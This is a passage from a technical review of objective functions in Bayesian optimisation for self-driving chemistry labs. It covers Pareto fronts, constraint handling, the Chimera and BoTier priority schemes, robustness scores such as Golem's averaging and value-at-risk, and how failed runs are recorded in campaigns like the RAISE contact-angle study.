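*Novelty-aware evolutionary Bayesian optimisation for multi-objective discovery science* (Aqeeli, Leelawat and Shorthouse, 2026) tested such hybrids on ten simulated problems, with 18 starting samples and 12 batches of eight. With five objectives, the hybrid reached more than five times the hypervolume of the purely Bayesian search, and about seven times that of a search that drew random Chebyshev weights for each batch. The differences were small on simple problems with two objectives, and the hybrid did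 worse than the purely Bayesian search when there were many input variables.

Aqeeli and colleagues then added a bonus for candidates unlike those already in the batch. They tested this version by having the software pick from recorded results in four existing data sets, including one from a Suzuki coupling. It had the highest average hypervolume on three of the four. They have not yet run it in a live laboratory, where the software could also propose recipes with no recorded results.

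### Fronts can still reward bad samples

Keeping objectives separate prevents a good result on one measurement from hiding a poor result on another. In the electrochromic-film campaign, the team noticed this way that defects were growing. But a Pareto front also keeps any sample that is best on one measurement, however poor its other results are.

In the constructed reaction, the product goes on to turn into waste. With yield and selectivity as objectives, every reaction time up to the yield's peak is on the Pareto front, even the shortest, because a shorter reaction is always more selective. The search rules out only times beyond the peak, which are worse on both objectives.

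Reizman and colleagues' run 10 would also remain among the best trade-offs. Its yield was only 43.4%, but no other run can dominate it because it had the highest turnover number of its campaign. A search that maximizes hypervolume would gain little from more runs like it, since run 10 adds only about 0.4% to the hypervolume of the three runs in the earlier table when both axes start at zero. A reference yield of 80% would exclude it entirely, but the designer would then have set a minimum yield after all.

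Adding another objective doesn't remove such samples, because a sample on the front for two objectives stays there with three, except in some cases of ties. A flawed third objective also lets in more bad samples. For example, if the designer of the green emitter added quantum yield, a sample too dilute to measure properly could join the front because its reading was inflated.

A false reading can also remove good samples from the front. If a detector fault gave recipe A an area of 300,000, A would dominate B and C and be the only recipe left on the front. Its hypervolume for area and linewidth would be 5,800, about 20 times that of the real front.

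Comparing objectives can expose a weak one. Liu and Kalinin had two measures of how well the microscope's forward and backward scans agreed, the difference in height and the correlation between the scans. During a campaign that included both good and bad scans, the correlation-based reward stayed mostly near one value while the height-based reward varied smoothly, so they preferred the height-based one. This check works when somebody can tell a good scan from a bad one without using either reward. It wouldn't reveal something that none of the objectives measures, such as the work-up that Schweidtmann and colleagues left out.

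### When a single score is better

Wakabayashi and Otsuka consider weighted sums useful when a single utility can express the experimenter's preference. Such a utility is easiest to define when everything has a price. For example, if waste disposal is the only cost considered, the productive end of the morpholine front earns more per cubic metre of reactor than the clean end when the margin on a kilogram of product is more than 2.14 times the cost of disposing of a kilogram of waste. Below that ratio, the clean end earns more. A manufacturer who knows both figures could optimize profit directly and would have little use for most of the 26 points.

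A single score also makes sense when there is only one intended use. A company that coats one type of plastic has one temperature limit, so it needs the most conductive film that can be made below that limit and can ignore the rest of Ada's front. Sometimes the chemist has already set thresholds and ranked the goals. In one of Haddadnia and colleagues' simulated tasks, the software had to bring the spectrum of silver nanoparticles close enough to a target and then use less seed solution.

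The front is more useful when several people will use the results for different purposes, or when nobody knows yet how steep the trade-off is. A campaign that optimizes a single score can still produce a front afterwards if it saves its separate measurements. That front will probably be detailed around the samples the score favoured and sparse elsewhere.

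## Constraints and goals ranked by priority

A coating that must be processed at 230 °C is useless on a plastic that warps at 200 °C, however well the coating conducts. A requirement like this should be a limit, because a weighted score would let better conductivity make up for the excess heat. Catalyst cost is usually different, since most chemists would pay a little more for a much higher yield. A requirement belongs in the score if the scientist can name a realistic gain that would excuse missing it.

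### Known, measured and unknown limits

*Bayesian optimization with known experimental and design constraints for chemistry applications* (Hickman, Aldeghi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes limits on an experiment's settings from limits on its results. It also distinguishes limits known beforehand from those discovered only by running experiments.

| Limit | Example | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
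| On settings, known in advance | At most 100 °C in water, at most 66 °C in tetrahydrofuran | Checks each candidate before proposing it |
| On a measured outcome | At most 5% impurity | Predicts the impurity with a surrogate |
| Discovered only by failing | Whether a chemist can make a proposed molecule | Estimates the chance of success from earlier attempts |

Experimenters should give the software every limit they already know, so that it never has to learn those limits itself. *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints* (Gelbart, Snoek and Adams, 2014) gives the example of reagents that explode in certain combinations, which nobody wants to find by trial and error.

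Hickman and colleagues' software accepts any rule the user can write as a short program. It draws random settings, discards those that break the rule and searches among the rest. This becomes slow when the rule allows less than about 1% of the search space. The method also can't handle exact equalities, but these are easy to remove. If four volumes must add up to 250 microlitres, as in the dye campaign, the software can choose three and calculate the fourth.

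Known limits can remove much of the search space. In one simulated reaction, two pumps could each run at up to 200 microlitres per minute, but neither could run more than twice as fast as the other, and their combined rate had to stay between 10 and 310. Together, these limits exclude about 60% of the possible combinations of flow rates.

A prediction can also stand in for an unknown limit. In a search for battery molecules, the team used a program to estimate the probability that a synthesis route exists, and allowed only the 959 of 1,408 candidates with an estimate above 0.9. This avoided wasting effort on molecules the program rejected, but it also meant the search could not reveal whether any of those rejections were wrong.

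Limits discovered through failed experiments are the hardest to learn, because each attempt shows only whether it succeeded. A measured impurity of 5.2% shows that a recipe nearly passed, but a failed synthesis doesn't show how close it came to working.

### Expected improvement with a limit

The usual way to handle a measured limit is to fit one surrogate to the score and another to the limited quantity, then multiply expected improvement by the probability of staying within the limit:

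EI_c(x) = EI(x) · P(c(x) ≤ L), with P(c(x) ≤ L) = Φ((L − μ_c) / σ_c).

Here c is the limited quantity, L is the limit, and μ_c and σ_c are the surrogate's prediction and standard deviation for c.

In the first example of expected improvement, the best score was 80, and the loop preferred candidate B to candidate A. Suppose impurity must now stay at or below 5%.

| Candidate | Expected improvement | Predicted impurity | Chance of passing | Product |
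|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.17 | 4% ± 1 | 84% | 1.82 |
| B | 3.81 | 6% ± 2 | 31% | 1.18 |

The loop now runs A. B still has a real chance of passing, so the loop could choose it in a later round if nearby results lower its predicted impurity.

The best score in this formula has to come from a sample that passed. If the software used a score of 88 from a sample with 9% impurity, A's expected improvement would fall to almost zero and the loop would choose B. If no sample has passed yet, there is no valid best score, so Gelbart and colleagues ignore the score and run the candidate most likely to pass.

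When there are several limits, the software usually multiplies the probabilities of meeting each one, which assumes that the limits are independent. If each of five limits has an 80% chance of being met, the combined chance comes out at 33%. But if all five depend on the same temperature and tend to fail together, the true chance could be close to 80%, and the search would be too cautious.

The limit and the score can sometimes be measured in separate experiments. Gelbart and colleagues describe a company developing a low-calorie cookie that at least 95% of tasters must like. The company can calculate the calories easily but needs a panel to judge the taste. Their method picks a promising recipe, then chooses which quantity to measure based partly on the cost of each measurement. A laboratory could likewise run a quick purity check before a slow stability test.

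### Why penalties are hard to set

A simpler method is to subtract a penalty from the score of any sample that breaks the limit. Suppose the limit is 5% impurity, and one recipe yields 80% with 5% impurity while another yields 90% with 8%. If the penalty is 2 points for each percentage point of impurity above 5%, the second recipe scores 84 and ranks higher despite breaking the limit. The penalty must be more than about 3.3 points per percentage point for the first recipe to rank higher, and the designer would need to know both recipes' results to calculate that threshold.

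A huge penalty prevents this but distorts the surrogate. If yields run from 60 to 90% and half the samples lose 1,000 points, the standard deviation of the scores is about 500. A difference of 10 percentage points in yield is then only 0.02 standard deviations, which the surrogate can easily mistake for noise. The surrogate also has to fit a sudden drop in score at the limit.

Gelbart and colleagues compared the two approaches by tuning a text-analysis model and a neural network. With ordinary Bayesian optimization, they gave any result that broke a limit a very poor score, such as a 90% error rate for the network. Modelling the limits separately worked better in both tests, which the team attribute to the sharp jumps in the penalized scores. Each comparison had only five runs per method, and neither involved a laboratory. But the same problem would affect a chemical campaign. Möller and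 colleagues' agent, for example, recorded a 180-degree contact angle for failed droplets, which was effectively a large penalty.

### Chimera's order of goals

Limits work well when the designer knows where to set them, but a chemist may know only that yield matters more than cost and that a small loss of yield is acceptable. *Chimera* (Häse, Roch and Aspuru-Guzik, 2018) turns this kind of preference into a single score. The user ranks the goals by importance and gives each a tolerance, as a fraction of the range of results seen so far.

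Take five invented recipes, with a 10% tolerance on yield and a 25% tolerance on cost.

| Recipe | Yield (%) | Cost (€) | Passes on yield | Passes on cost | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95 | 40 | Yes | No | 3 |
| Q | 92 | 22 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| R | 88 | 18 | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| S | 60 | 8 | No | Not considered | 4 |
| T | 15 | 5 | No | Not considered | 5 |

1. Yields run from 15 to 95%, a range of 80 points. The tolerance is 8 points, so the floor is 87%, and P, Q and R pass.
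2. Among those three, costs run from €18 to €40. The tolerance is €5.50, so the ceiling is €23.50, and Q and R pass.
3. Q and R meet both goals, so yield decides between them.
4. P comes next because it passed on yield. Yield also decides the order of S and T.

Chimera produces this order by shifting the values so that recipes that meet the yield requirement score better than those that don't, regardless of cost. The unsmoothed score has jumps, which the team replaced with steep S-shaped curves. Too much smoothing made the search miss the tolerances, but the results varied little over a wide range of smoothing.

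As with the moving scales described earlier, a bad recipe can change the order of good ones. Without T, yields range only from 60 to 95%, so the floor rises to 91.5%, and R falls short of it and drops below P. Häse and colleagues found no sign that relative tolerances slowed their searches. Relative tolerances are convenient when nobody knows what is achievable, but a chemist who needs a yield of at least 87% should set that number directly.

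### The 2018 tests

Häse and colleagues compared Chimera with Walker and colleagues' 2017 penalty score. They first evaluated six sets of mathematical functions on a grid. Chimera's predicted optimum was closer to the true one than the penalty score's on four sets, about as close on one and slightly farther away on the other. On that last set, the penalty score sometimes improved the secondary goal by making the main one worse, which Chimera is designed to prevent.

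They then tuned a virtual robot that injected samples into a chromatograph. A neural network trained on 1,500 real experiments predicted the results. The goals, in order of priority, were a strong signal, a small sample and a short run. Each method ran 50 campaigns of 400 simulated experiments with loose limits and another 50 with tight ones.

| Limits | Signal (counts) | Sample (µL) | Time (s) |
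|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | At least 1,250 | At most 15 | At most 70 |
| Tight | At least 2,000 | At most 7.5 | At most 54 |

Chimera and the penalty score performed similarly when the limits were loose. When the limits were tight, no settings could meet all three. Chimera met the first two sooner than the penalty score did and left the third unmet, which is what someone who ranked the limits in that order would want.

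In a third test, the team designed a simulated chain of four light-absorbing molecules that had to carry energy efficiently over a long distance with little energy loss. They tried all six orders of the three goals. Every order led to designs within all the tolerances, but by different routes. Progress was faster when the top two goals didn't conflict, so the team suggests choosing such an order where possible. That is reasonable if the scientist has no strong preference, but otherwise it puts the speed of the search ahead of the scientist's priorities.

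These tests give good evidence that Chimera follows the order it receives. They give less evidence of how it performs in a laboratory, where few campaigns can run 400 experiments. Hickman and colleagues used a budget of 100 experiments in the simulated two-pump reaction, ranking a yield target of 90% above low cost. Every method they tried reached high yields quickly, and their own optimizer cut costs fastest. Most of the best recipes saved money without giving up yield, so the test involved few hard trade-offs between the two goals.

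### BoTier's tiers

Haddadnia and colleagues designed BoTier so that, unlike with Chimera, the software can model the measurements before combining them. It uses fixed thresholds, so a sample's score doesn't depend on the other samples:

Ξ = min(ψ₁, t₁) + H(ψ₁ − t₁) · min(ψ₂, t₂) + H(ψ₁ − t₁) · H(ψ₂ − t₂) · min(ψ₃, t₃) + …

Each ψ is a goal to maximize, t is its threshold, and H is 1 if the goal has reached its threshold and 0 if it hasn't. The second goal therefore adds to a sample's score only after the first has reached its threshold, and increasing a goal past its threshold doesn't raise the score further.

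For the five recipes, let ψ₁ be the yield as a fraction, with a threshold of 0.87, and let ψ₂ be 1 − cost/50, with a threshold of 0.5, which corresponds to a cost of €25. P scores 0.87 + 0.20 = 1.07, S scores 0.60 and T scores 0.15. Q and R both score the maximum, 0.87 + 0.50 = 1.37.

Chimera would use yield to distinguish Q from R, but BoTier gives no credit for improvement beyond the last threshold. If the search should keep lowering the cost, the designer can set the last threshold to a value that no experiment can reach. With a cost threshold of €0, for example, R scores 1.51 and Q scores 1.43.

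Haddadnia and colleagues describe scaling the goals to between 0 and 1 as optional, but with negative values, passing the first goal can lower the score. If P's cost entered the formula as −40, P would score −39.13 and rank below S, which failed on yield.

Preferences about the experiment's settings are easy to include as goals. In the team's simulated Suzuki coupling, the goals were a yield of at least 65%, reagents costing no more than €3,500 per mole of starting material, and a temperature of at most 85 °C. The software calculated cost directly from the recipe and list prices, so only yield needed a surrogate model. The palladium catalyst, at €131,700 per mole, dominated the cost. The search could use up to 5 mol% catalyst, but the cost goal limits it to about 1.9 mol%, even with the smallest allowed amounts of the other reagents.

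The team could have imposed the cost and temperature goals as known limits, since both depend only on the settings, but ranked them below yield instead. If no cheap recipe reaches a 65% yield, the search can allow a higher catalyst cost, whereas a hard limit on cost would restrict it to recipes that fall short of that yield.

### BoTier against other methods

Haddadnia and colleagues found that BoTier met the goals in fewer experiments than Chimera on all four mathematical problems, even when both combined the measurements before modelling. In the Suzuki simulation, only BoTier with a separate model for each measurement met all three goals within 50 experiments; Chimera and a search based on expected hypervolume improvement did not. Testing an evenly spread sample of recipes quickly produced high yields, but those recipes required too high a temperature or cost too much.

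The hypervolume search usually needed many more experiments than BoTier, because it spent some of them on trade-offs nobody had asked for. It needed about as many as BoTier on two of the chemical problems where the goals conflicted little. Walker and colleagues' penalty score often took longer to meet the top goals, but on the mathematical problems it met the full set with about as many experiments as BoTier.

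Every test used a formula or a model fitted to earlier data, and the team chose difficult but achievable thresholds for the mathematical problems. Success meant meeting those thresholds, which BoTier aims for directly and a hypervolume search does not. The results support using a ranking when the scientist already has one, but they can't show whether that ranking is right.

The team also checked whether BoTier and Chimera ranked 10,000 points similarly on each of twelve problems. The rank correlation was at least 0.97 on ten of them, but only 0.38 and 0.58 on the other two, which were versions of the same problem. The team attributed the low correlations to the many values close to the thresholds, where small differences in the calculations change which goals count as met.

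### Results at the limit

A search with a limit often ends very close to that limit. Once yield exceeds its required minimum, lowering cost takes priority over raising yield further, so the search moves toward lower-cost conditions, even if they reduce yield, until it reaches the minimum. For example, the recipe that Reizman and colleagues recommended gave the minimum required yield.

Constrained expected improvement can avoid the constraint boundary because it favors candidates that are likely to meet the constraints. A candidate predicted to lie exactly on a limit has a 50% chance of passing, and one that lies on five independent limits has about a 3% chance. *Fast and Accurate Bayesian Optimization with Pre-trained Transformers for Constrained Engineering Problems* (2024) lists this as a weakness. If the best recipe is at the boundary, the search may need extra measurements nearby before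 trying it.

Measurement noise lets some failing recipes pass. Suppose the minimum yield is 87%, a recipe's true yield is 86%, and the measurement has a standard deviation of 2 points. The recipe then has a 31% chance of passing on one reading. If the search tries eight such recipes, the chance that at least one passes is 95%. Such recipes are also likely to be cheap, so one of them may well become the winner.

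Gelbart and colleagues address this by requiring a minimum probability, such as 95%, that the recipe really meets the limit. In this example, a recipe measured once would need a yield reading of at least 90.3%, while one measured four times would need an average of only 88.6%. The laboratory can therefore choose between repeating measurements and rejecting some good recipes.

*Bayesian Optimisation* (2025) instead recommends the recipe with the highest product of predicted score and probability of passing. A recipe predicted to score 82 with an 84% chance of passing ranks below one predicted to score 75 with a 99% chance. But if the designer subtracts 60 from every score, the first recipe ranks higher, even though the recipes and their chances of passing are the same. Requiring a minimum probability of passing avoids this problem.

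### Rankings that are too loose or too strict

A wide tolerance on the first goal lets the second determine the ranking. If the tolerance on yield in the Chimera example rises from 10 to 50%, the floor drops to 55% and S passes. Costs among the passing recipes now run from €8 to €40, so the ceiling is €16 and only S meets it. S therefore ranks first with a yield of 60%, even though yield is still listed as the most important goal. R, Q and P follow in order of cost.

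A strict ranking also rules out trades that most chemists would accept. With the original yield floor of 87%, a recipe that yields 87% and costs €40 ranks above one that yields 86% and costs €10. Above the floor, a recipe that yields 88% for €23 ranks above one that yields 95% for €24, because only the cheaper recipe meets the cost goal.

Lowering the floor to 86% would fix the first comparison but create the same problem at 85%. A chemist who objects to both results doesn't have a strict order of priorities. A score that sets how much each percentage point of yield counts against the other goals would fit better.

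## Rewarding results that survive process variation

A recipe can meet every limit in the laboratory that developed it and still fail in another. The heater there may run two degrees hot, or the yield may vary from day to day at the same settings. An objective function based on one result per recipe doesn't account for either problem.

### Inexact settings and scattered results

Suppose one recipe gives a 90% yield at its set temperature, and the yield falls linearly to 40% at 2 degrees either side. A second recipe gives 80% throughout that range. If the temperature errors spread evenly from −2 to +2 degrees, their average size is 1 degree, so the sharp recipe averages

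90 − 25 × 1 = 65%.

The flat recipe is then 15 points better. The sharp recipe has the higher average only if the errors stay within 0.8 degrees.

Repeat runs may not reveal that a recipe's yield falls steeply when the temperature shifts. A laboratory with a very good thermostat could run such a recipe three times and get a 90% yield each time, so a term that rewards agreement between repeats would favour it. The objective needs to include the yields at neighbouring temperatures, weighted by how often the process will reach them.

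Results can also vary when the settings are exact, because of instrument noise or differences between batches of raw material. Averaging over neighbouring temperatures doesn't capture this variation, so the objective needs a separate term for the spread at each setting. That term should normally exclude instrument noise, because otherwise it would partly reward samples for being easy to measure. If separately made samples have a standard deviation of 5 points and repeated readings of one sample have a standard deviation of 3, the term should penalize only the variation between the samples themselves, which has a standard deviation of √(25 − 9) = 4 points.

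### How Golem averages over errors

Aldeghi, Häse and colleagues (2021), in *Golem*, presented a program that replaces each measured result with an estimate of the average result under inexact settings. It works in five steps:

1. The software fits a regression tree to the results so far. The tree divides the search space into boxes and predicts one constant value in each.
2. The user supplies a probability distribution for the error in each setting. The distribution can have hard limits, since a pump can't deliver a negative volume.
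3. For each recipe already tried, the software calculates the probability that the delivered settings fall in each box.
4. It multiplies each box's value by that probability and adds up the products.
5. The optimizer receives this sum as the recipe's score and proposes the next experiment.

The score is

g(x) = Σ f_m · P(x + δ is in box m),

where x is the intended setting, δ is the error and f_m is the value in box m.

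Suppose the laboratory has measured the sharp recipe at its set temperature, where it yields 90%, and at 1.5 degrees either side, where it yields 52.5%. A tree with one box per measurement puts the boundaries halfway between them, at 0.75 degrees either side of the set temperature. The errors fall in the middle box 37.5% of the time, so the score is 0.375 × 90 + 0.625 × 52.5 = 66.6, close to the true average of 65. If the nearest other measurements were 5 degrees away, the middle box would cover every possible error and the recipe would still score 90, because the method can't detect a sharp peak without measurements close to it.

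Golem works with any optimizer because its output is an ordinary list of settings and scores. It can also rescore a finished campaign for a factory with looser controls. During a live campaign, each new result changes its tree, so the scores of earlier recipes change too.

### Where Golem helped

Aldeghi and colleagues tested six search methods on eight simulated problems with two settings each, running 50 campaigns per method with Golem and 50 without. In one set of tests, the settings were exact during the campaign and errors would arise only in later use. Three Bayesian optimizers and a grid search found robust recipes faster with Golem on all eight problems, but a genetic algorithm and random search were faster with it on only half.

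Random search rarely samples the edges of the search space, so the tree has little data there. Forcing it to sample the edges brought its performance close to the grid's. The genetic algorithm probably had the same problem, and it also discards low-scoring recipes, so it can't return to one that would score higher under a later tree. Even a grid gives no information about what happens when an error carries the process outside the allowed range. The team suggest taking some measurements beyond the range from which the final recipe will be chosen.

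Golem's advantage was smaller on some problems when the errors were present during the campaign, because the software then attached results to the wrong settings. In tests with three to six settings, Golem gave no significant benefit under these conditions if only one or two settings were inexact. It made the search worse in one of the 108 tests in that series.

The chemical example was a chromatography protocol with six settings, in which a larger peak area meant that more of the sample reached the detector. The team used 1,386 runs to estimate how errors in the settings would affect the peak area. An error in the tubing volume with a standard deviation of 10% of its range reduced the expected area from over 2,000 units to about 1,500, and an error of 20% reduced it to just above 1,000. The best tubing volume hardly changed, so a chemist who underestimated this error would overestimate the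 peak area but still choose the right volume. The best sample loop volume was about 0.04 millilitres for an assumed error of 10%, 0.06 for 20% and 0.08 for 30%, so a wrong estimate of that error would lead the chemist to choose the wrong volume.

The team then ran campaigns on a simulation of the instrument, with errors in both volumes. They used Chimera to require an average area of at least 1,000 units and then reduce the spread. The search took a mean of fewer than 50 experiments to reach the required average. But in 20 to 34% of campaigns, depending on the optimizer, the final recipe's true average was below 1,000 although Golem had estimated it to be above 1,000. When the team subtracted 1.96 standard errors from the estimate before applying the limit, all 50 repeat campaigns produced a recipe that met the requirement.

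With errors in all six settings, 42 to 78% of campaigns had found a passing recipe after 200 experiments. Aldeghi and colleagues stress that reducing the errors is better where possible. Their formula assumes that errors in different settings are independent. This may be false if, for example, a warmer liquid is less viscous, so the pump delivers a different volume.

### Other ways to score robustness

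A recipe can have a high average yield and still fail occasionally. Suppose a third recipe yields 88% when the temperature is within 1.9 degrees of its target and 20% otherwise. Its average yield is 84.6%, which is higher than the flat recipe's, but one batch in 20 fails.

There are three common alternatives to the average:

- Mean minus spread: E[f(x + δ)] − k · SD[f(x + δ)], where k sets the penalty on the standard deviation.
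- Worst case: the minimum of f(x + δ) over a chosen range of errors.
- Value-at-risk: the largest v for which P(f(x + δ) ≥ v) ≥ α, where α is the required probability.

The table applies them to the three recipes, with k = 1 and α = 90%. All values are percentage yields.

| Recipe | At the set temperature | Average | Mean minus spread | Worst case | Value-at-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90 | 65 | 50.6 | 40 | 45 |
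| Flat | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Third | 88 | 84.6 | 69.8 | 20 | 88 |

Value-at-risk ranks the third recipe first because the recipe fails in only 5% of batches, less than the 10% that the formula allows. If α were 96%, the recipe's value-at-risk would drop to 20. The worst-case score depends just as strongly on the chosen range of errors, and would be 88 if the designer included only errors up to 1.8 degrees. Aldeghi and colleagues warn that worst-case scores tend to be conservative and can select recipes with poor average performance.

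Some methods subtract the variance instead of the standard deviation, which makes the ranking depend on the units. With yields in per cent, the third recipe has a variance of 220, so it ranks far below the flat one. With yields as fractions, the variance is 0.022, and the third recipe scores higher, at 0.824 against 0.80.

All of these scores require some knowledge of the errors. Kinnunen, Mikkola and colleagues (2026), in *Maximally Robust Satisficing Bayesian Optimization*, fix the acceptable quality t instead and look for the recipe that tolerates the largest error:

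ρ(x) = the largest r for which f(x + δ) ≥ t whenever ‖δ‖ < r.

For a required yield of 75%, the sharp recipe tolerates an error of 0.6 degrees, the third 1.9 and the flat one at least 2. This approach suits a process that will move to a factory whose precision nobody knows yet. With several settings, somebody still has to decide how an error of one degree compares with an error of one microlitre. The method did well in most of the team's simulated tests, but an ordinary search was more efficient when t was close to the best achievable result.

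Campaigns with several objectives can also use value-at-risk. *Robust Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization Under Input Noise* (2022) defines it as sets of values that all the objectives reach together with probability α. A separate 90% guarantee for each of two objectives would be weaker, because both might hold in only 80% of batches.

### Noise that changes with the conditions

Most surrogates in materials work assume the same amount of scatter at every setting, according to Wakabayashi and Otsuka. In practice, noise also changes between instruments and batches of material, as *Heteroscedastic Gaussian Process Q-learning for Sample Efficient Experimentation* (2026) points out. In chemical measurements, it often grows with the signal. Zhang, Semochkina and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-objective reaction optimization under uncertainties using expected quantile improvement*, simulated this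 with a rule from analytical chemistry:

log₁₀ σ = 0.85 · log₁₀ f − 1.70.

The standard deviation is 0.14 for a signal of 10 and 1.0 for a signal of 100, so the absolute spread rises about sevenfold while the relative spread falls from 1.4% to 1%. Penalizing absolute spread would favour weak signals, while penalizing relative spread would favour strong ones.

The team's search scores each recipe by a cautious estimate from the surrogate instead of its mean prediction, and it can repeat an earlier condition. In simulations with heavy noise, a rival method based on hypervolume approached the true Pareto front and then moved away from it after about ten rounds, possibly because lucky readings made the front look better than it was. The team's method worked better when it ran each condition several times. With single runs and heavy noise, a method based on random weights sometimes came closer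 to the front, but its results clustered at one end.

Zhang and colleagues also used their method on a real esterification in a flow reactor. They took three samples at each of 20 starting conditions and then ran 40 guided steps. The resulting front had 20 recipes, with productivity from 2.66 to 195 grams per litre per minute and 2.9 to 8.5 grams of waste per gram of product. They didn't run a competing method on the reactor, so the experiment shows that the approach is practical but not that it is better. The cautious estimate protects only against misjudging a recipe's performance at its set conditions, and doesn't test whether the recipe would still perform well if the heater drifted.

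Results can vary more between machines than on any one of them. *Noise-Aware Optimization in Nominally Identical Manufacturing and Measuring Systems* (Schenk, Hernández-del-Valle et al., 2025) studied three 3D printers of the same model with close serial numbers. The team had earlier found variations of up to 3% within a printer and 11% between printers. In this study, they adjusted layer height and material flow so that each printed part would have its expected weight.

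A search for one setting that suited all three printers left persistent errors on individual machines, while separate searches brought each printer close to the target. This makes sense because each printer had a consistent offset. If one prints parts 5% too heavy and another 5% too light at the same setting, increasing the flow improves the second printer's parts but makes the first's even heavier. Separate calibration is better for someone who controls all the machines. A shared robust recipe is more useful when nobody knows which machine will run it.

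### How a reproducibility term goes wrong

A reaction that makes no product yields 0% on every run, so its standard deviation is zero. A search that only minimizes spread will choose it. A search that treats yield and spread as separate objectives may also keep it on the Pareto front, because no productive reaction can have a smaller spread.

Subtracting the spread from the mean works only if the penalty weight, k, is modest. A dead reaction, which always yields nothing, scores 0 for any k. A recipe with an average yield of 60% and a standard deviation of 12 percentage points scores 60 − 12k, so the dead reaction scores higher once k exceeds 5. Golem's simulated chromatography campaigns showed a milder version of this conflict, since settings with a small spread also tended to give a small peak area.

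Relative spread, the standard deviation divided by the mean, doesn't fully solve the problem even though it is undefined when the mean is zero, because it shrinks when something adds a constant background to the signal. Suppose a fluorescent product gives readings of 100 ± 20 counts, a relative spread of 20%. If a steady background adds 300 counts, the readings become 400 ± 20 and the relative spread falls to 5%, although the product is as variable as before. An optimizer could lower the relative spread this way by choosing a solvent that fluoresces or a setting that lets in more stray light.

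A saturated detector can cause a similar error by giving its maximum reading every time. The same thing happens if the software calculates spread after applying a desirability function, because every result above the target becomes 1.

To fix this, the designer should subtract the background, measured on a blank at the same settings, and calculate the spread from unsaturated readings before any capping. The designer should then set a minimum for average performance and reduce the spread only among recipes that meet it. Aldeghi and colleagues used Chimera this way. The minimum excludes the dead reaction however strongly the designer values consistency. It should itself be a useful level of performance, because the search will often end close to it.

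### The cost in repeat runs

The spread of results is much harder to measure than their average. If results follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation after three runs extends from about half the measured value to more than six times that value. After ten runs, it still extends from 0.7 to 1.8 times the measured value.

A search for the smallest spread will also tend to select recipes whose spread was underestimated by chance. With three runs per recipe, the measured standard deviation has a 6% chance of being less than a quarter of the true one. Among 50 equally variable recipes, about three will look at least four times as consistent as they are.

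*Machine learning-led semi-automated medium optimization reveals salt as key for flaviolin production* describes how researchers decided how many times to test each growth medium for pigment-producing bacteria. They filled a 48-well plate with a single medium and found that three or four repeats usually kept the relative error below 10%. With that many repeats, a plate holds 12 to 16 different media instead of 48.

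Software can reduce the number of repeat runs by repeating only where it helps. *Efficient Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization for Risk-Aware AutoRL* (2026), which tunes learning algorithms, builds on RAHBO, a method that runs every candidate a fixed number of times and fits separate surrogates to the mean and variance. The paper instead sets the number of runs according to the estimated uncertainty. Some repeats are still necessary because, as Wakabayashi and Otsuka note, sparse single runs make it hard to tell whether a difference comes from the material or from noise.

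Schenk and colleagues found that parts printed one after another generally varied more than parts printed at the same time, probably because the equipment and surroundings drifted. Three samples made at the same time can therefore make a process look more reproducible than it will be over a week.

If inexact settings are the main concern, varying them deliberately is better than repeating the same conditions. Three runs of the sharp recipe at its exact temperature all give 90%. Three runs at 2 degrees below, on target and 2 degrees above give 40, 90 and 40%, which reveals the recipe's sensitivity to temperature with the same number of experiments. The flaviolin researchers similarly added 10% noise to the composition of their control medium. Production showed no change beyond the 10% noise level over five to six cycles.

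## Failed runs, outliers and implausible readings

In automated experiments, pumps stop, cameras lose track of droplets, and some recipes make nothing. Epps, Volk and colleagues (2021) built a simulator of a quantum-dot reactor from more than 1,000 real syntheses, 4.5% of which had produced no usable measurement. If failures at that rate are independent, a campaign of 50 runs has a 90% chance of at least one failure. The designer has to decide beforehand what the software should record when a run fails.

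### Four events that one penalty confuses

The simulator models random equipment failures separately from recipes whose dots emit no light, because only the latter provide information about where to search. A laboratory needs to make similar distinctions in its records.

| What happened | Example | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| The condition is impossible | A mixture stronger than the stock solutions allow | No score, and a corrected limit on the settings |
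| The run failed | A film peeled off, or a pump stopped | The failure and its cause, with a poor score only if the recipe caused it |
| The measurement failed | The software could not find the droplet's edge | A missing score, after trying to measure again |
| The result is bad | The reaction made no product | The measured value |

It isn't always obvious whether the recipe or the equipment caused a failure. Rerunning a recipe that worked earlier is a good test, because if it fails too, the equipment is probably at fault.

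A Gaussian process can handle a missing score, since it doesn't need a result for every setting. But if the software adds nothing to the data, the surrogate stays the same and the acquisition function may pick the same recipe again. The designer therefore needs to limit retries and then block that recipe for a while.

The software can also learn which conditions are impossible, but this uses up experiments. In one of Möller and colleagues' simulated campaigns, the agent designed metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals made of metal nodes and organic linkers. Only 420 of the 2,800 combinations could exist, and the agent's program gave the others a score of zero. The optimizer learned from the zeros. Only one of the nine starting designs was possible, compared with 14 of the 21 that it chose later.

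Half of the 30 evaluations tested impossible designs. The optimizer also chose the same network shape 18 times out of 21, so the campaign revealed little about the other six shapes. The agent then listed 109 designs known to be possible, and the next 50 evaluations all succeeded.

### The RAISE contact-angle campaign

Möller and colleagues ran their droplet campaign on RAISE, a robot that mixes liquids and photographs droplets of them on a surface. The task was to mix water, ethanol and a surfactant, sodium dodecyl sulphate (SDS), to get a contact angle (the angle at which the droplet's edge meets the surface) within 1 degree of 65. The agent's program recorded every failure as 180 degrees, a reading that would mean the liquid did not wet the surface at all.

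| Stage | Ethanol allowed | New evaluations | Failures recorded as 180° | Best angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original campaign | 0–60% | 14 | 1 | 70.3° |
| Corrected limit | 0–50% | 7 | 2 | 68.6° |
| False readings removed | 0–50% | 5 | 0 | 68.1° |
| Final experiment | 50% | 1 | 0 | 67.8° |

The first recipe gave 71.4 degrees, and the optimizer soon reached 70.3 with no ethanol. It then proposed 60% ethanol. The robot mixes two stock solutions and can guarantee only half the concentration of each, so it rejected the recipe, and the program recorded 180 degrees. This was 115 degrees from the target, while the two starting recipes had missed it by 6 to 8. The next eight suggestions were all below 20% ethanol, and none improved on 70.3 degrees. The false reading had steered the search away from both the impossible mixture and mixtures of 20 to 50% ethanol that the robot could make.

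The operator then told the agent about the stock limit. The agent lowered the maximum to 50% ethanol and started a new campaign with the 13 valid readings, leaving out the 180. Within two runs, it found a mixture with 32% ethanol that gave 68.6 degrees.

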